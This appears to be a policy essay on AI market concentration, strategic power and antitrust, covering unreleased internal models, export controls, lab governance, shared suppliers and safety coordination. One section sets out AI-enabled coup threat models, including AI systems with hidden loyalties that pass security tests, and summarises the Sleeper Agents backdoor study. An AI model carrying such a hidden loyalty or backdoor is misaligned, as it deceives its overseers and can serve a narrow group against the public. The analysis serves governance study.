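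The current evidence on consumer subscriptions best fits Brent Crude AI, because the services are close substitutes and frontier training is expensive. Programming looks more like Big AI, since customers strongly prefer the most capable models. An authority could see which way the market is moving by tracking how many months the best open models trail the leaders and how much it costs to stay that close. A growing gap would suggest Big AI. If the gap stays at four months, a rising cost would suggest Brent Crude AI and a falling cost would suggest Generic AI.

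## What market measures miss about strategic power

Gahntz's four scenarios sort companies by how much they can earn, but a lab can also gain strategic power, the ability to shape what others can do, from a model it hardly sells or doesn't sell at all. Giving about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview can't have changed Anthropic's market share much. But by choosing those partners, Anthropic decided who could use the model to look for security flaws and who had to wait.

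In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls one form of this power private governance. A company's terms of service can determine what research people may do with a model, or when they lose their accounts, much as a public rule would. Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. Of these conditions, an antitrust authority would mostly examine whether people could replace the provider.

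### Models that labs use but don't sell

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that had guided research on algorithms for decades. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could do substantially better. The new method takes n^1.9992. The second assumption concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the new exponent is 2.9995 instead of 3.

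An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. They had tried similar approaches themselves without success.

Sales figures could not have revealed this ability, because the algorithm is worth almost nothing as a product. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps. The result also doesn't show how far the internal model was ahead of the public one, because the public model might have found the algorithm too with as much compute. A fair comparison would give both models the same unsolved problems and the same amount of compute.

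Labs also use their models to do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. This rose to $2,400 by October, according to OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. That month, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

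Counting a lab's use of its own AI would barely change its market share. If 2,000 researchers each used $2,400 of AI a day for 250 days a year, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in a single quarter. The dollar amount matters much less than the faster progress the lab makes on its next model.

### How a hidden lead could grow

If a better model speeds up research, a lab that is ahead may pull further ahead. Its rivals can also catch up by reading its papers, hiring its staff or studying the models it releases. A simple way to combine the two effects is

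lead after t months = L × e^((k − c) × t)

L is the starting lead, in months of progress, and e is about 2.718. k is the extra research speed the leader gains from each month of lead, and c is the fraction of the lead rivals close each month. The lead grows if k is larger than c.

Suppose a lab starts three months ahead and can therefore do research 30 percent faster than its rivals, so k is 0.1:

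| Fraction of the lead that rivals close each month (c) | Lead after one year (months) | Lead after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The leader could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell one only slightly better than its rivals'. Prices would keep falling and market shares might hardly move, even as the real lead grew from three months to ten. Keeping the best model internal would also make c smaller, because rivals couldn't study that model.

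A lab has good reasons not to withhold its best model for long. It needs revenue to pay for compute, and the best model usually earns the most. The research speedup from using the model internally may also be small. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as its usage figures suggest, because compute is limited and the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If agents did half of all research work ten times faster and people did the other half at the old speed, research would go only 1.8 times faster overall. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they still needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

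To measure unsold capability, an authority could ask each lab when it first used a model internally, when it released the model, and how the model's test scores then compared with those of the best public model. OpenAI, for example, was running experiments on Astra in July 2026 and had not released the model by 28 August, when it gave notice to Cursor. An authority could also track the share of research tasks that agents complete unaided and the share of compute that goes to unreleased models. OpenAI itself thinks companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI.

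### Many companies, two countries

Akimitsu calculates the index of frontier-model releases both by company and by the developer's country. The company index stays near 500, while the country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026.

The 2026 figure is fragile because it covers only 23 models, those released up to July. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that produces 5,539 is 16, 6 and 1. Moving a single model between the two largest countries would change the index to about 5,200 or 5,950. The 2025 data are more reliable because they cover 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, which gives an index of between 4,040 and 4,150, still more than eight times the figure by company.

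A country-level index is useful to the extent that a government can control the companies on its territory. The US government exercised some of this control on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government has no market share because it sells no models, but it controlled access to two of the best for 19 days.

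China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. A foreign company that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could keep using it, but might have to wait for a licence before getting the next model.

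Akimitsu relates this kind of power to work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They distinguish two abilities of a state that controls a network. It can cut others off from the network, and it can gather information that passes through it. Export controls are an example of the first. A government could use the second by demanding that its labs hand over the requests they receive from foreign companies.

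A better measure than the country-level index would be how much of a country's AI use a foreign government could stop, and how quickly. Suppose 50 percent of a country's use goes through American APIs, 30 percent runs on downloaded Chinese models and 20 percent runs on local ones. The US government could stop half of that use within days. The Chinese government could stop almost none of it at first, though the downloaded models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

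Combining a country's labs into one total also exaggerates how united they are. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and either can challenge an order in court. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Fried describes a contest over who sets the rules for access to frontier models, both between governments and labs and between states.

### Who decides inside a lab

Market share counts a company as a single decision-maker and doesn't show who makes its decisions. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few AI leaders had gained.

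Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows unusually clearly who controls one lab. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing this vote, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

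Squaring vote shares understates this control. The founders' 50.1 percent contributes 2,510 points, about the same concentration as four equal shareholders, but a holder with more than half of the votes wins every time. The Banzhaf index is better suited to voting. It counts how often each voter could change the result by switching sides, across all possible combinations of the other votes. By this measure, Anthropic's founders have all the power on the questions their share covers, and the other shareholders have none. In a company with holdings of 49, 49 and 2 percent, all three shareholders would have equal power, because any two of them make a majority.

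Formal votes can also overstate control. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff's threat to resign helped reverse the decision. That threat worked because OpenAI needed its researchers, and it would be weaker if AI agents could do most of their work.

For daily decisions, the best measure might be the smallest number of people who could remove the limits on a lab's strongest model or secretly change how it behaves. An auditor could find this number by checking who has access to the model's weights, how many approvals a change needs, and whether anyone outside the management team sees the records.

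### Several labs with one supplier

Several models may seem to be independent alternatives but run on the same cloud or on chips from the same supplier, as Marciniak points out. An authority could measure this dependence for each supplier:

exposure = sum of (each lab's share × the fraction of its service that would stop without the supplier)

In a market where four labs have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, one cloud company might run half of the first lab's service, none of the second's, all of the third's and half of the fourth's. The market's exposure to that company would then be 20 + 0 + 20 + 5, or 45 percent. The HHI would be 3,000 whether or not the labs shared this supplier.

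The result depends on how long the supplier is unavailable. A cloud company that shuts down its data centres stops its customers' models immediately. If TSMC stopped making chips, the chips already installed would keep working, and the loss would grow over months and years as labs became unable to replace them or add more. The calculation should therefore cover outages of a day, a month and a year separately.

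FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in August 2026 that competition among model developers looked healthy and that the biggest risks lay in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He worried that monopoly suppliers could squeeze the labs, or that a company could buy control of something they all need. A government, a saboteur or an accident could also stop several labs at once by disrupting a supplier they share, even if that supplier charges a fair price.

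### Taking political power without a monopoly

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe how AI could remove that obstacle:

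- **Replacing people.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project could train systems that pass security tests but secretly serve them. Military robots might behave normally until the day of the coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a lab or government could be the only ones with AI that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

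None of these routes requires a monopoly. A head of government doesn't need a stake in any lab. A lab with 5 percent of all model sales might still supply the software for most of an army's drones. Exclusive access does require a lead, but the lead could be in a model that isn't for sale.

The possibility of hidden loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The study shows that training can miss a hidden instruction, but not that a loyal army is possible, because inserting flaws when a date changes is much simpler than pursuing a person's interests for years.

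Institutions change slowly, which makes a sudden coup less likely in the near future. Before AI can replace soldiers and officials, governments have to buy it, test it and trust it with weapons and decisions, and the public could object at many points along the way. But each purchase may look sensible by itself, and people may not notice when the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders is no longer a real check on power.

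Another reply is that rivals would resist. If several labs had comparable models, they could help a government find hidden loyalties and defend against attacks. Davidson and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that labs share their strongest systems with several parties and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If five suppliers each ran a fifth of an army's systems, a hidden loyalty in one would affect only that fifth. Concentration therefore still matters to their argument, but among the state's suppliers rather than in the whole market.

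A government can also shut down a dangerous lab. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the US government can act quickly against a company. This power is a good defense against a coup by a lab's leaders, but not against one by the head of government, who would control it.

Nobody can estimate the probability of such a coup from past cases, because there are none. An authority could still track some of the conditions for one, such as the share of military and government work that depends on one developer's models, whether independent experts have tested those models for hidden loyalties, and whether a person still has to approve the use of force.

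### Rivalry, concentration and safety

More rivals would make exclusive access less likely, but they might also make labs less careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a race in which each lab cuts back on safety for fear that others will release first, although all would prefer to slow down together. He cites a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, and so does letting teams know more about one another's progress. Publishing measures of unsold capability could therefore make a race worse. Reporting them confidentially to a regulator would reduce that risk.

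Concentration makes oversight easier because a regulator has fewer companies to inspect, but it also leaves fewer rivals to resist if someone misuses the technology. Suppose a careful release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident and a hasty one has a 4 percent chance. Suppose each lab also has a 1 percent chance of attempting a takeover, which succeeds 50 percent of the time if there are no rivals and 5 percent of the time if there are four.

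| Labs | Chance of at least one accident (percent) | Chance of a successful takeover (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| One careful lab | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Five hasty labs | 18.5 | about 0.25 |
| Five careful labs | 4.9 | about 0.25 |

With these invented numbers, five hasty labs are better than one careful lab only if a takeover is at least 70 times as bad as an accident. If the five are careful, the threshold falls to about 16 times. Rules that make every lab careful therefore reduce the conflict between competition and safety, though they don't remove it.

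European officials disagreed about this conflict in September 2026. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, reports that the Commission's president planned to bring labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier development. The two positions are compatible if the authorities, rather than the labs, set the limits.

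The antitrust chief's argument is stronger for risks to customers than for risks to other people. Customers who can leave have some protection against a chatbot that gives them bad advice. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect others, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so competition alone won't produce enough of those safeguards.

### When labs agree to slow down

Labs could avoid a race by agreeing on limits, but agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under antitrust law. Amodei called for the industry to slow down that September, and *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted an antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its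 own work* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the three labs had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal without asking about their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires them to examine the companies' power and the agreement's effect on competition. This table applies those general principles to several kinds of cooperation that Felstead lists:

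| Cooperation | Main antitrust concern |
|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | Small, if the labs don't discuss prices or product plans |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | The details could reveal unreleased products |
| Sharing compute for safety research | Labs could learn one another's capacity and costs |
| Setting common safety standards | Established labs could write rules that exclude a newcomer |
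| Pausing development at a danger threshold | Competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce |

Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that courts are unlikely to uphold a bare agreement to restrain innovation, though he thinks a sufficiently powerful threat might change that. He doesn't trust competitors to choose the right amount of innovation, because they would choose the most profitable amount. He prefers a standard-setting organisation, whose members can agree not to use a product it has found unsafe. Courts usually uphold reasonable safety standards. In a case about commercial refrigerators, a court said someone challenging a standard had to show discrimination, or conduct that was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

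Companies can use standard-setting organisations to exclude rivals. In the Allied Tube case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a vote at a fire-safety organisation to keep plastic conduit out of its building code. A group of labs that do not release their model weights could similarly write a safety standard that no open-weight model could meet. A standard-setting body could guard against this by including government officials and independent experts, publishing its evidence and letting excluded developers appeal.

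The law is less settled on whether safety can justify a real loss of competition. In National Society of Professional Engineers (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. One member of a US Chamber of Commerce expert panel, quoted by Bologa, thinks this case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competitive harm at all. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but wanted official guidance. The Department of Justice could provide this guidance through business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement.

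Labs have had less guidance since December 2024, when the two American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Lawfare published a proposal to restore and update them, so that labs would know the agencies would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about joint testing, but a pause is a harder case. An article in Lawfare quotes one leading lab as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Each lab can adopt such a policy alone, but if labs work out the terms together, it starts to look like an agreement.

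Many people doubt the labs' motives. The Trump administration called their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Mistral and other European companies accused American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*).

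Whether a pause protects the leaders depends on whom it covers. If it applies only to models above today's best, a lab six months behind can use a six-month pause to catch up, but if everyone has to stop, the leader keeps its lead. An authority could therefore ask whether followers remain free to improve, which is easier to establish than motives.

A pause could also be expensive for customers. If the price of a given level of capability normally falls by 71 percent a year, stopping that fall for six months would leave the price about 86 percent higher than without the pause. The cost would be much lower if labs paused only frontier development and kept making existing capabilities cheaper.

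Labs would also have to agree on what to do with compute left idle by a pause. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the compute it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute (OpenAI). A pause covering only one class of model might therefore slow research much less than it appeared to.

Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a law don't have to agree with one another. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce serious risks. But legislation takes longer than a private agreement, and a national law doesn't bind labs that operate only abroad.

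### Was antitrust ever about political power?

It may be unfair to criticise antitrust for missing political power. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The State of Competition in the AI Stack* describes a conference where one participant said that competition policy isn't designed for existential or safety risks. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly asked whether conduct raises prices, reduces output or harms quality and innovation. Judges can test claims of such harm with evidence, and companies can roughly predict what is legal.

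An older tradition in antitrust had aims beyond protecting consumers. When Senator John Sherman argued for the first federal antitrust law in 1890, he compared control over the necessities of life to the power of a king. In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that Congress had also wanted to limit large concentrations of economic power for social and moral reasons, whatever their economic results. Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) helped replace this view with a narrower focus on consumers.

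The older concern about political power persists. As head of the Antitrust Division, Slater argued that AI could concentrate control over speech even more than today's digital platforms do, because the preferences built into one model can spread to many products. She proposed competition as the remedy. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market power. If Zingales is right, even an antitrust authority that cares only about prices has a reason to watch companies' political influence.

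Political power would be a dangerous legal test. There is no accepted index for judging when a lab has too much of it, and a government could use a vague standard to punish labs it dislikes or make them obey. Breaking up a lab could then increase the state's power more than it reduced the company's. Amodei treats the balance of power between state and society as a separate policy area, which seems wiser than leaving it to merger review.

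Existing antitrust law can still address some strategic power if an authority defines the market around the right customers. Suppose two labs each have 5 percent of all model sales but are the only ones approved to supply an army, which buys equally from both. If they merge, the HHI for the whole market rises by only 50. The HHI for models the army can use rises from 5,000 to 10,000, which gives the authority a strong case against the merger. This method works only when there are customers and sales, so it can't address the power of a lab that keeps its strongest model for itself.
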